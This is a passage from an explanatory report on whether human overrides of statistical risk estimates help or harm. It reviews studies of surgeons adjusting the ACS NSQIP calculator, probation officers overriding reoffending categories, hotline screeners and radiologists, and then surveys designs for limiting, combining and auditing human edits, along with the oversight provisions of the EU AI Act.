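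| Infection at the surgical site | 12.4% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 1.5 |

The calculator bases its limits on the spread of predicted risks among everyone who has the same operation, although Bilimoria and colleagues say that the adjustment keeps the risk within the estimate's confidence interval. The spread is wide because some of these patients are fit and others are critically ill. A confidence interval shows how precisely the model has estimated the risk for patients with given characteristics, and it could be quite narrow for a common operation. The limits prevent a surgeon from entering a risk of 60% for an average hemicolectomy patient, but they allow edits far larger than the model's own uncertainty might justify.

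One setting also changes the estimates for every outcome. A surgeon who chooses level 2 because of a patient's weak heart also raises the estimated risk of infection, and multiplies the estimated odds of death by almost nine. A single fact is unlikely to justify all of these changes. Fixed levels can also erase differences between patients. Two hemicolectomy patients with estimated risks of death of 0.5% and 8% would both move to 9.6%, despite the 16-fold difference in their original estimates.

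If surgeons can only raise estimates, the average estimate can also become too high, even when every increase is correct. Suppose the calculator gives 100 patients a calibrated risk of 10%. A surgeon correctly recognises that 20 of them have a risk of 26% and raises their estimates to match. The other 80 must then have an average risk of 6%, but their estimates stay at 10%. The edits improve the Brier score but raise the average estimate to 13.2%, although only 10% of the patients have the complication.

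Bilimoria and colleagues tested the adjustment by giving 80 surgeons ten invented cases, which included problems that were not among the calculator's inputs. On each case, 80% to 100% of the surgeons chose an answer within one point of the most common answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers counted as agreement. If the most common answer was in the middle, surgeons answering at random would have agreed 60% of the time. The invented patients had no outcomes, so the test could not show whether the adjustments were accurate. Bilimoria and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the existing predictors may already reflect the missing problems indirectly.

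The American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* lists the current version as 4.0.4, with parameters last updated in April 2026. The College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* still describes an adjustment that only raises risks, and says surgeons should use it only for significant risk factors that the other entries do not capture.

### What surgeons' judgment adds

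An adjustment can help only if surgeons know something about a patient's risk that the calculator does not capture. To test this, Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition*, asked surgeons just before they operated whether the patient's risk of complications was lower than average, average or higher than average. They compared the answers for 216 patients with a model built from the same kind of data as the College's calculator.

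The surgeons' answers alone predicted complications with an AUROC of 0.70. Clinical data alone reached 0.83, and so did a model that used both. The surgeons' answers were informative, but the clinical data seem to have already captured most of that information. A surgeon who raised the calculator's estimate because of such a feeling would often be counting the same evidence twice.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the combined model ran from 0.77 to 0.89. It also measured only how well predictions ranked patients by risk, not calibration. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) reports that surgeons rated 40% of the patients as higher risk than average and 14% as lower. These ratings don't show whether the surgeons would have adjusted the calculator's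 estimates. A surgeon who rates a frail 85-year-old as higher risk than average may agree entirely with the calculator. A better test would show surgeons the calculator's estimate and ask whether the patient's risk was higher or lower.

In Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues' *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (2022), surgeons predicted death about as well as two risk calculators did, and predicted kidney failure better. Before 150 emergency operations at a large Pittsburgh hospital, 17 surgeons estimated the risk of death and several complications. Their AUROC for death was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the American College of Surgeons' calculator and 0.85 for POTTER, a calculator designed for emergency surgery. For kidney failure, the surgeons' AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 and 0.72 for the calculators. Many patients had come from other hospitals, and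 Huckaby and colleagues suggest that the surgeons may have accounted for factors the calculators could not, such as delays in diagnosis or transfer.

Huckaby and colleagues also looked at calibration, but their main method, comparing the median estimate with the share of patients who had the outcome, is unreliable. Surgeons' median estimate for death was 8.5%, and 15% of patients died, so the researchers concluded that surgeons had underestimated the risk. But well-calibrated estimates can easily have a median below the death rate. If nine patients have a 5% risk and a tenth has a 95% risk, the median is 5% although the average is 14%. The result for abdominal infection is harder to explain this way, because surgeons' median estimate was 15% and only 9% of patients had one.

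Most of the Pittsburgh surgeons did not routinely use calculators, so the study does not show how they would have edited an estimate. The study and the University of Florida trials described earlier suggest that surgeons can match a calculator on some outcomes and do much worse on others. The College's adjustment moves all outcomes together, so surgeons cannot use it to change only the estimates for outcomes they predict well.

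Two other studies tested the adjustment levels without asking surgeons to choose between them. In *Can the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accurately Predict*, Scotton, La Greca and colleagues (2023) calculated the risks of 2,749 Italian emergency patients at all three levels. Without adjustment, the calculator predicted 133 deaths, close to the actual 131, but only 80 cases of pneumonia when there were 153. With every patient raised to level 3, it predicted 155 cases of pneumonia.

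Level 3 could have made the predicted death rate far too high, though. *Evaluation of the Performance of ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Long, Hildreth and colleagues, 2020), a study of 227 emergency patients, found predicted death rates of 5.7%, 8.5% and 14.8% at the three adjustment levels, while 7.9% of patients died. Both studies measured at least overall calibration, but they tested the adjustment as a crude recalibration for a whole group, so neither shows whether surgeons can pick out the individual patients who need it.

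### Officers who override reoffending scores

Probation services use actuarial tools that add up points for facts such as criminal history and drug use, then convert the total into a risk category. In the US federal system, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment gives people 0 to 18 points and places them in one of four categories, which determine how closely officers supervise them. An officer can override the category if a supervisor approves.

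*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people assessed by officers between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode 10.6% of the risk categories, and about 99% of those overrides raised the category. Nearly half of the overrides followed a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and officers put 93% of that group in the highest category. Most of the other overrides were at the officer's discretion.

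The table shows how many of the people with overrides were arrested again within two years, grouped first by their original category and then by their new one.

| Category | People originally in it | People in it after overrides | Rearrested, by original category | Rearrested, by new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
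| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The original categories separated these people fairly well, apart from the 33 in the highest one. After the overrides, people in the moderate and high categories had the same rearrest rate. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 overall, from 0.66 to 0.51 (hardly better than chance) for sex-offence overrides, and from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides.

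Part of this drop is automatic, because putting nearly everyone in one category removes the ranking among them, even if they all belong there. But if they had belonged there, they should have been rearrested more often than other people. Instead, 15.0% of them were rearrested, compared with 18.9% of the full sample. Cohen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, in which people with overrides were rearrested about as often as others in their original category.

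The categories have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them directly, but rearrest rates still give a rough picture of calibration. Cohen and colleagues compared people who had overrides with people who had similar scores and backgrounds but no override. A calculation from their fitted model gives a rearrest rate of about 39% for people in the comparison group whose own scores put them in the high category, and 17% for people whom officers had moved into it. A judge or officer who assumed "high risk" meant the same thing for both groups would have greatly overestimated the second group's chance of rearrest.

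However, the study counted an arrest for any new offence, which may not be the outcome officers had in mind. An officer who puts someone convicted of a sex offence under the closest supervision may be thinking of a rare but very serious crime. That could be a reasonable decision about supervision, but it makes the category misleading as an estimate of how likely rearrest is.

The reasons officers gave suggest they often counted evidence twice. Over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were things the tool already measured, such as drug problems, criminal history or employment. Cohen and colleagues think officers may have felt the tool gave these facts too little weight. Some officers also raised a person's risk category for reasons that had little to do with risk, such as the extra work that electronic monitoring or collecting fines would create.

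Research on other tools has produced similar results. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied overrides in Ontario in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Cohen and colleagues summarise four older studies. Two are *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) and *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018). The other two are studies of young people, by Schmidt and colleagues (2016) in Canada and McCafferty (2015) in Ohio.

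| Study | People | Categories changed | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 2021 | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% up | Generally worse |
| Canada, 2012 | 26,150 | 35% for sex offences, 15% for others | About 90% up | Worse |
| Canada, 2018 | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% down | Worse among those changed |
| Canada, young people, 2016 | 388 | 74% for sex offences, 42% for others | All up | Worse |
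| Ohio, young people, 2015 | 11,008 | 7% | Not reported | Slightly worse, not significant |

These studies mostly measured how well the categories ranked people, so they provide little direct evidence about calibration, but the direction of the overrides offers a clue. If a tool is calibrated, people whose risk it understates must be balanced by people whose risk it overstates, as in the example of the 100 surgical patients. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a recommended standard in which staff change 5% to 15% of assessments, half of them up and half down. Officers who raise nearly every category they change are either correcting a tool that understates risk or being cautious, and the federal rearrest rates suggest they are being cautious.

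Upward bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the officers in Guay and Parent's study lowered risk categories more often than they raised them and still made the predictions worse. They changed only 237 cases, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides, but would rather see officers use them sparingly. Without that option, officers might still supervise low-risk people too closely, or enter false answers to get the category they wanted. False answers would be worse than an open override, because they would corrupt the original score and leave researchers with nothing to compare.

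### Screeners who rejected wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a US child-abuse hotline, where screeners decide which reports need investigation. They see a computed risk score and need a supervisor's approval to override some of the recommendations based on it. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, so researchers could compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones.

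*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that hotline screeners changed their decisions after a risk-scoring tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval. If the hotline had acted on the scores automatically, it would not have had this protection against wrong scores.

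When a fault corrupts a score, a person who knows the details of the case has information that the score does not reflect, even if the tool was designed to use it. A screener who hears an alarming report and sees a low score therefore has good reason to suspect a mistake. Many probation officers lacked this advantage. Those who cited a person's drug problem were usually repeating something the tool had already counted correctly.

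The hotline study is indirect evidence about calibration, because screeners decided whether to investigate and did not enter a new probability. They rejected wrong scores more often, but they may also have rejected many correct ones. The finding supports letting people override an obviously faulty score, but it doesn't show that they could replace it with an accurate one.

### When an override changes the outcome

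Records show what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. In the simplest case, the outcome is missing altogether. A patient who never has an operation cannot have a surgical complication, and Huckaby and colleagues left out patients who declined surgery or whose surgeons did not offer it. If surgeons had correctly turned away the patients most likely to die, the study would have excluded some of their best judgments.

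A related problem arises when the outcome exists but the override has changed it. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 people a 10% chance of rearrest. An officer thinks the true figure is 30% and places them all under close supervision. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

| What is true | Rearrests without close supervision | Rearrests with it | Who appears right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer is right, and supervision prevents crime | 30 | 10 | The tool |
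| The tool is right, and supervision has no effect | 10 | 10 | The tool |
| The tool is right, but closer supervision detects more crime | 10 | 30 | The officer |

The official record contains only the figures in the third column, so the first two cases look the same in it, although the officer prevented 20 rearrests in one and none in the other. In the last case, the override seems to have been accurate only because officers were watching more closely. Scoring both estimates against the recorded outcomes would give precise answers for all three cases, but two of those answers would be wrong.

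This problem affects all the reoffending studies in which overrides changed supervision. Cohen and colleagues argue that effective supervision does not explain their results, because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether they grouped people by original or new category. But both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate had to be the same, and it cannot be used to estimate how many arrests there would have been without the overrides.

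The comparison within the high category is more convincing. Officers had moved some people into this category, while others were there because of their scores. Both groups were assigned the highest level of supervision, but 17% of the first group and about 39% of the second were rearrested. Unless supervision worked much better on the first group, its members were less risky than their new category implied. Whether their original, lower category was right remains unknown, because nobody observed them under lighter supervision.

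The surgical studies largely avoid this difficulty. Scotton and colleagues and Long and colleagues calculated the adjusted risks for research, so the adjustments could not have affected anyone's care. Marwaha and colleagues and Huckaby and colleagues recorded surgeons' opinions just before operations that were going ahead anyway. A worried surgeon might still have operated more carefully or sent the patient to intensive care. If that prevented a complication, the surgeon's accurate warning would look like a false alarm.

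De-Arteaga and colleagues' main finding also avoids this problem, because they could identify a wrong score by recalculating it, without waiting to see what happened to the child. But the outcomes alone could not show whether the screeners' overrides kept children safer, because an investigation can both prevent harm and uncover harm that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

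## Tests of ways to let people correct a model's confidence

An organisation that lets staff correct a model's confidence has to decide what they may change and how to use the figures they enter. Researchers have tested several designs, and some improved forecasts or decisions. But most of the tests scored single-number forecasts or yes-or-no answers, so they are indirect evidence about calibration.

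| Design | What the person can change | What the tests measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on edits | The figure, within a limit | Forecast error | Blocks large edits that are justified |
| Ban on small edits | The figure, by a lot or not at all | Forecast error | Encourages oversized edits |
| Written reason | The figure, after giving a reason | Forecast error | Time |
| Request for missing facts | An adjustment that a formula then uses | Forecast error | Needs past cases to fit the formula |
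| Delegation | Everything in some cases, nothing in others | Treatment decisions | Some cases get no human check |
| Prediction set | The answer, within a list | Correct answers | Forces an error if the list omits the truth |
| Confidence training | Anything | Self-confidence and correct answers | Needs practice cases with known outcomes |
| Altered display | Anything | Correct answers, or agreement with the model | Shows users a false number |

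### Limits on the size of edits

People often reject a model once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could make small changes to its predictions. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of real high-school students on a maths test. They could use a statistical model based on the same nine facts they saw, and they knew that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.

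In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. The share was 76% among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule half of the forecasts. Both of these groups ended up with smaller errors than the people who could not change the forecasts.

The size of the limit hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second study with 816 people, 47% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People who chose the adjustable model changed its forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, less than the limits allowed.

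In a third study, with 818 people, the researchers decided at random who could edit the first ten forecasts. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged did best, and significantly better than people who could edit freely. For the next ten forecasts, participants chose a method. Those offered capped edits made smaller errors than those offered free editing, mainly because they stayed closer to the model.

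A cap therefore helps by getting people to use a model they would otherwise reject. It does not make their edits informative, and these participants had no private information to add. If an organisation can use the model's figure directly, the right comparison is with the unedited model, and the edits brought no clear gain over it. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that participants often made the forecasts worse, but argue that wider use of the model may justify this.

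They tested single numbers, but the arithmetic of a cap on probabilities is simple. By the formula given earlier, if nobody can move a calibrated probability by more than 10 percentage points, edits that add no information cannot raise the expected Brier score by more than 0.01. A cap in percentage points is loose near certainty, though. It allows a move from 89% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by 12. A cap of 0.5 in log-odds would allow 50% to become 62%, and 90% to become 94%. (The steps of the Surgeon Adjustment Score, described earlier, can be far larger.)

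One way to restrict edits is to ban small ones, which company records suggest are often a waste of effort. Paul Goodwin and colleagues tested this in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, an experiment in which people adjusted demand forecasts for products with occasional promotions. The ban reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and led some people to make adjustments that were too large. Under such a ban, a planner who wants to add 3% might have to choose between adding 10% and adding nothing. The forecasts in the experiment became less accurate as a result.

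Another group could edit freely, but the software advised them to adjust in promotion periods and leave other periods alone. They used the system somewhat better but often ignored the advice, and their accuracy did not improve either. They also found the advice less acceptable than the other group found the ban.

### Defaults and written reasons

Making edits slightly harder has worked better than forbidding them. Goodwin's earlier paper, *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), reports an experiment using sales series that special events sometimes disturbed. In one version, the statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it. In another, the person had to record a reason for each change. In both versions, people used the forecasts better and accuracy improved.

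A default may work only if people have to explicitly request to change it. Green and Chen's prefilled form, which people could type over, worked no better than an empty one. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the explicit request is only one possible explanation for their different results.

Requiring people to give a reason discourages edits made on a whim and lets later reviewers see what the person thought they knew. The reason may still be a poor one. The US probation officers described earlier often cited facts the tool had already counted. Software could compare each reason with the model's inputs and warn the person about any overlap before the edit takes effect. The warning would sometimes be wrong, because a model can have a fact and still give it the wrong weight.

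### Asking for the missing fact

Suppose a model predicts demand of 1,000 units from past sales. A planner who has seen the same sales figures also knows about a new contract for 100 units, and predicts 1,100. If the software averages the two predictions, it gets 1,050, which counts only half of the new contract. Palley and Satopää (2023) describe this as a general weakness of simple averages, which give too much weight to information that everyone shares and too little to what only one person knows.

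People seem to make a similar mistake when they combine predictions themselves. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. If the planner always gives each prediction a weight of one half, the planner adds too little when there is a contract. When there is no contract and the planner predicts 1,060 after misreading the sales history, the same weight adds 30 units of error.

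Software can avoid both problems by asking how much the model should adjust its forecast to reflect information that the person has and the model lacks, instead of asking for a new forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call this a private information adjustment in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The algorithm uses the answer as an input, so the person does not set the final figure.

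The advantage comes from human inconsistency. A person who makes a whole forecast has to process the sales history again, and makes random errors in doing so. Someone who reports only the adjustment leaves the history to the model. In symbols, if z is the true effect of the private information:

new forecast − model's forecast = z + error in reading public data + error in judging private facts

reported adjustment = z + error in judging private facts

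Suppose z has a standard deviation of 60 units, and the two errors have standard deviations of 50 and 20. If the software ignores the planner, the private facts contribute an error of 60 units. If it makes the best use of the planner's whole forecasts, that part of the error falls to about 40. With the planner's reported adjustments instead, it falls to about 19.

The gap provably grows with the errors people make in using public data, shrinks with the errors they make about private facts, and disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters. Experiments with students and Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions.

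Goodwin's experiment seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because asking for an adjustment instead of a revised forecast was the least successful of his three methods. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. People asked for an adjustment can make any change they like, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked only about information the algorithm had not used.

Neither experiment dealt with ranges, but this design could still set a range's width without asking the planner to draw one. Analysts could measure how much of the variance in the model's error past adjustments explained. If they explained 36%, the software would make the range 20% narrower, as in the earlier example. This requires a record of similar cases, which does not exist for a one-off event such as a factory fire.

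### Fixed rules for combining and recalibrating

A fixed rule treats the person's estimate as evidence and uses a formula to calculate the final estimate. The simplest kind recalibrates only the person's estimates. If a doctor's past probabilities have a calibration slope of 0.5 and no overall bias, the software halves the log-odds of each new probability, so a stated 90% becomes 75%.

A fuller rule also uses the model's probability:

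log-odds of final probability = a + b × log-odds of model + c × log-odds of person

Analysts choose a, b and c to fit past cases with known outcomes, so the weights allow for the person's overconfidence and for the overlap between the two sources. Suppose the fitted values are a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3. If the model says 60% and the doctor says 90%, the result is:

0.8 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 2.20 ≈ 0.98, or a probability of about 73%

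No such rule is safe in every setting, as the section on probability theory explained, but a rule with weights estimated from a few hundred similar cases has at least passed a test that a doctor's mental formula has not.

The weights can also vary from case to case. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose using human judgment to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm, after testing whether that judgment adds information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients with nearly identical data a 30% chance of being ill. Doctors mark 50 of them as worrying, and 60% of those turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The software should then show 60% for similar patients whom doctors mark and 20% for the others. If 30% of each group had been ill, the marks would have added nothing, and the software should ignore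 them.

The main objection is that people change what they report once they know that software will adjust it. The doctor in the example enters 90% and sees 73% in the patient's file. To get 90% into the file, the doctor has to enter about 99.8%. If many doctors do this, predictions entered at 99.8% will come true only 73% of the time, and the next fit will cut the doctor's weight from 0.3 to about 0.1. Getting 90% into the file would then take an entry of 99.999998%, so the entries will soon be poor evidence of what doctors believe.

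Rewards can reduce this problem. If the hospital judges doctors by the Brier score of the estimates they typed, before any adjustment, exaggerating worsens their expected score. But a doctor who cares more about the patient's treatment than about the score may exaggerate anyway. The alternative is to keep the formula secret, which is hard to defend to the people who sign for the result.

In *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, Goodwin (2002) acknowledges that mechanical rules for combining managers' judgment with statistical forecasts are powerful, but suggests that researchers should concentrate on software that helps people combine the two themselves. If staff resent a rule and stop taking their own estimates seriously, the rule no longer has useful judgments to combine with the statistical forecasts.

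### Giving each case to the person or the model

Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to ask who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's probability. At each level of the AI's confidence, they compared the options by the expected loss from wrong treatment decisions, and also counted the radiologists' time.

Under the best policy, the AI mostly handled the cases in which it was confident, and a radiologist working without the AI handled the uncertain ones. Cases rarely went to a radiologist with AI help, because radiologists made the errors described earlier and took longer when they could see the AI's probabilities. This conclusion depends on those errors. If radiologists learned to allow for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, having them work with the AI would become more attractive.

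Agarwal and colleagues calculated this policy from experimental data and did not test it in a hospital. Delegation would change the mix of cases that radiologists see. Suppose 15% of all patients have a finding, but 40% of the cases the AI is uncertain about do. A radiologist used to the ordinary mix may look at an X-ray from the uncertain group and estimate a 30% chance of a finding. If the radiologist's evidence is independent of the AI's, the right figure is about 62%. Radiologists who were well calibrated before delegation could become badly underconfident about the uncertain cases unless someone tells them how common the finding is in that group.

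The policy also means that if a scanner setting changes and the AI starts to give confident wrong answers, those cases will go to the AI and no radiologist will catch the errors. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cases that go to the AI, though this would use up some of the time saved.

### Prediction sets

Some systems give the user a short list of possible answers instead of a probability. A common way to build the list is conformal prediction. The software collects the scores the model gave to the correct answers in past cases. It then sets a cut-off that 95% of those scores pass, and in a new case it lists every answer whose score passes. If new cases resemble the old ones, the list contains the correct answer about 95% of the time, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated.

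Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez tested such lists in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), with 2,751 people who identified what was in images. People who had to choose from the list were correct more often than those who could also choose an answer outside it.

A longer list is more likely to contain the correct answer but may be harder to use. Suppose a list contains the correct answer 95% of the time, and people pick it out in 92% of those cases. They will get about 87% of all cases right. If a longer list contains the correct answer 99% of the time, but people pick it out in only 85% of those cases, they will get about 84% right. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez's method tries different cut-offs with real users and moves toward those that produce the most correct answers.

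The restriction forces someone who knows the right answer to give a wrong one when the list omits it. These omissions can be concentrated in one group even when average coverage is high. For example, a disease that affects 1% of patients could be missing from all of those patients' lists while overall coverage remained at 95%, leaving a doctor who recognised the disease unable to select it.

The experiment suggests that letting people choose labels outside a model's list can reduce accuracy when they have no private information. The list's coverage does not change, because users choose a label but cannot shorten the list. Since participants only chose labels, the experiment does not show what would happen if people edited a probability or a range.

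### Training people to judge their own confidence

Another approach leaves people free to change anything and tries to make them better judges of their own knowledge. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of doing this in a study of 241 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong before they stated their confidence. Another placed small bets on their answers. The third did 20 practice cases, saw the correct answer after each, and got a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

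Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration, but betting made no significant difference. Thinking of opposing reasons was also more mentally demanding than the other methods. People who had no training were the worst calibrated, yet they thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the opposing-reasons and feedback groups did.

The researchers then tested feedback with 117 people who saw an AI's answer and confidence after giving their own. Trained people were less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but did no better when it was wrong. Overall they made fewer errors, and their final answers were more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

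Much of that gain may have come from practice at the task. The trained group had seen 20 extra cases with answers, and they were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever side was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to the case, but it led to more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, as even a calibrated AI sometimes is. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before training its users.

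For people editing a model's probability, knowing when their own information adds something is more relevant than being well calibrated on their own. A planner whose own forecasts are perfectly calibrated can still count sales figures twice by adjusting for ones the model already used.

### Changing the number on the screen

If users give a good model's confidence too little weight, a designer could show them a higher number. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with tasks such as dating a painting or recognising sarcasm. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for people working alone.

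The researchers first modelled how people responded to advice, then searched for the display that would lead to the best final answers. They changed the advice with this formula:

log-odds shown = α × log-odds of advice + β

Here the log-odds are for the recommended answer, so the recommendation never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% confidence becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The version they chose exaggerated confidence, and people who saw it gave significantly more correct final answers. Compared with the original advice, British participants' accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities.

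This seems to conflict with Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which an overconfident AI helped people less than a well-calibrated one. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. Their AI was right 70% of the time, so blindly following it was a worse strategy. When advice is much more accurate than the user, almost anything that makes the user follow it will raise the user's accuracy.

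People can give more correct answers without becoming better calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues also report that people became more confident in the correct answer, but their measure adds confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when it is wrong. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise that score by claiming certainty every time. The exaggerated display could therefore have made people's probabilities less calibrated even while improving their choices.

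Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their correction on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. According to the theory, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are, and low ones higher. A standard formula gives the weight that a stated probability p receives:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers took from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The correction inverts the formula, so the software should show about 97% to make people act as if the probability were 90%.

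The researchers had 150 people decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 decide whether to approve loans. Recalibrating the model barely changed the correlation between its probabilities and people's decisions, but adding the correction to the recalibrated model raised it significantly. People's stated trust in the model stayed about the same.

Nizri and colleagues did not report whether the decisions were better. Decisions that follow a forecast perfectly can still be poor, for example if a planner cancels too many picnics.

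Both designs show the user a number that the designer knows is wrong, and the error can be large. Nizri and colleagues used an approximation to run their formula backwards, and the version printed in their paper turns a true 90% into 99.8%, so a user would see a failure risk of one in 500 when the real risk is one in ten. It turns a true 95% into more than 100%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users, and say that it isn't ready for practical use. Some of the harm would fall on people the designer never modelled, such as a patient, an insurer or a court that might later read the displayed figure as a real probability. Users may also notice that the figures are exaggerated, as Li and Steyvers's participants did with an overconfident AI, and then the exaggeration no longer corrects anything. If users learn that it was deliberate, they may also doubt figures that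 weren't exaggerated.

A designer can change the display without showing anything false. The method Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed, described earlier, adapts the display to the user's own confidence but still shows a true number.

### Auditing the edits

With any design, an organisation can find out whether edits help only if its software stores the model's estimate, the edited estimate, the outcome and the reason for each edit. The software should also store unedited cases and record each edit before the outcome is known. Storing the reasons lets a reviewer compare, for example, edits based on a signed contract with edits made because a range "looked too wide".

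The records then have to build up. Suppose a planner's edited 90% ranges really contain only 85% of outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a reviewer needs about 315 cases:

n = (1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05² ≈ 315

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Larger falls in coverage are much easier to detect.

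| True coverage of ranges labelled 90% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,855 |
| 85% | about 315 |
| 80% | about 85 |
| 75% | about 40 |

A planner who edits one product's range each month would need 26 years to reach 315 cases. One who edits 20 products would need 16 months, or longer if the outcomes for different products tend to fall outside their ranges at the same time. A surgical team that edits 40 risk estimates a year would need almost eight years, and by then the hospital will probably have replaced the model. People who make rarer decisions may never collect enough cases to tell whether their edits help.

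This calculation only tests the edited ranges against their labelled coverage. Comparing them with the model's ranges can take more data. If 9% of outcomes fall inside the model's range but outside the edited one, and 4% do the reverse, detecting the difference takes about 405 cases. Comparing continuous ranked probability scores can take fewer cases, because these scores measure how far each forecast missed by. Pooling data from similar staff or products also helps, although the average may hide large differences in the quality of each person's edits.

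An audit also has the problem that edits can change outcomes. A company can avoid this by storing every edit but acting on the model's original figure in a random share of cases. This is reasonable for printer paper orders but hard to justify at a child-abuse hotline, where it would mean ignoring screeners' warnings at random.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for assessing people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. (Ordinary demand forecasting is not on the list.) Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

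- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

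These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overrides make the output more accurate or better calibrated. A regulator could argue that oversight which makes estimates worse is not effective, but the article sets no test for this. It also mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, although the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight. A hospital could give its doctors every power the article lists while training them to distrust a model and letting them replace its calibrated probabilities with worse ones.

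The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and these logs could supply part of an audit. It does not specifically require the logs to include the edited probability or the patient's outcome.

### The case for free override

All limits on edits rest on the assumption that the person rarely knows something decisive. If people know such things often enough, limits do more harm than good, and that threshold may be lower than it seems.

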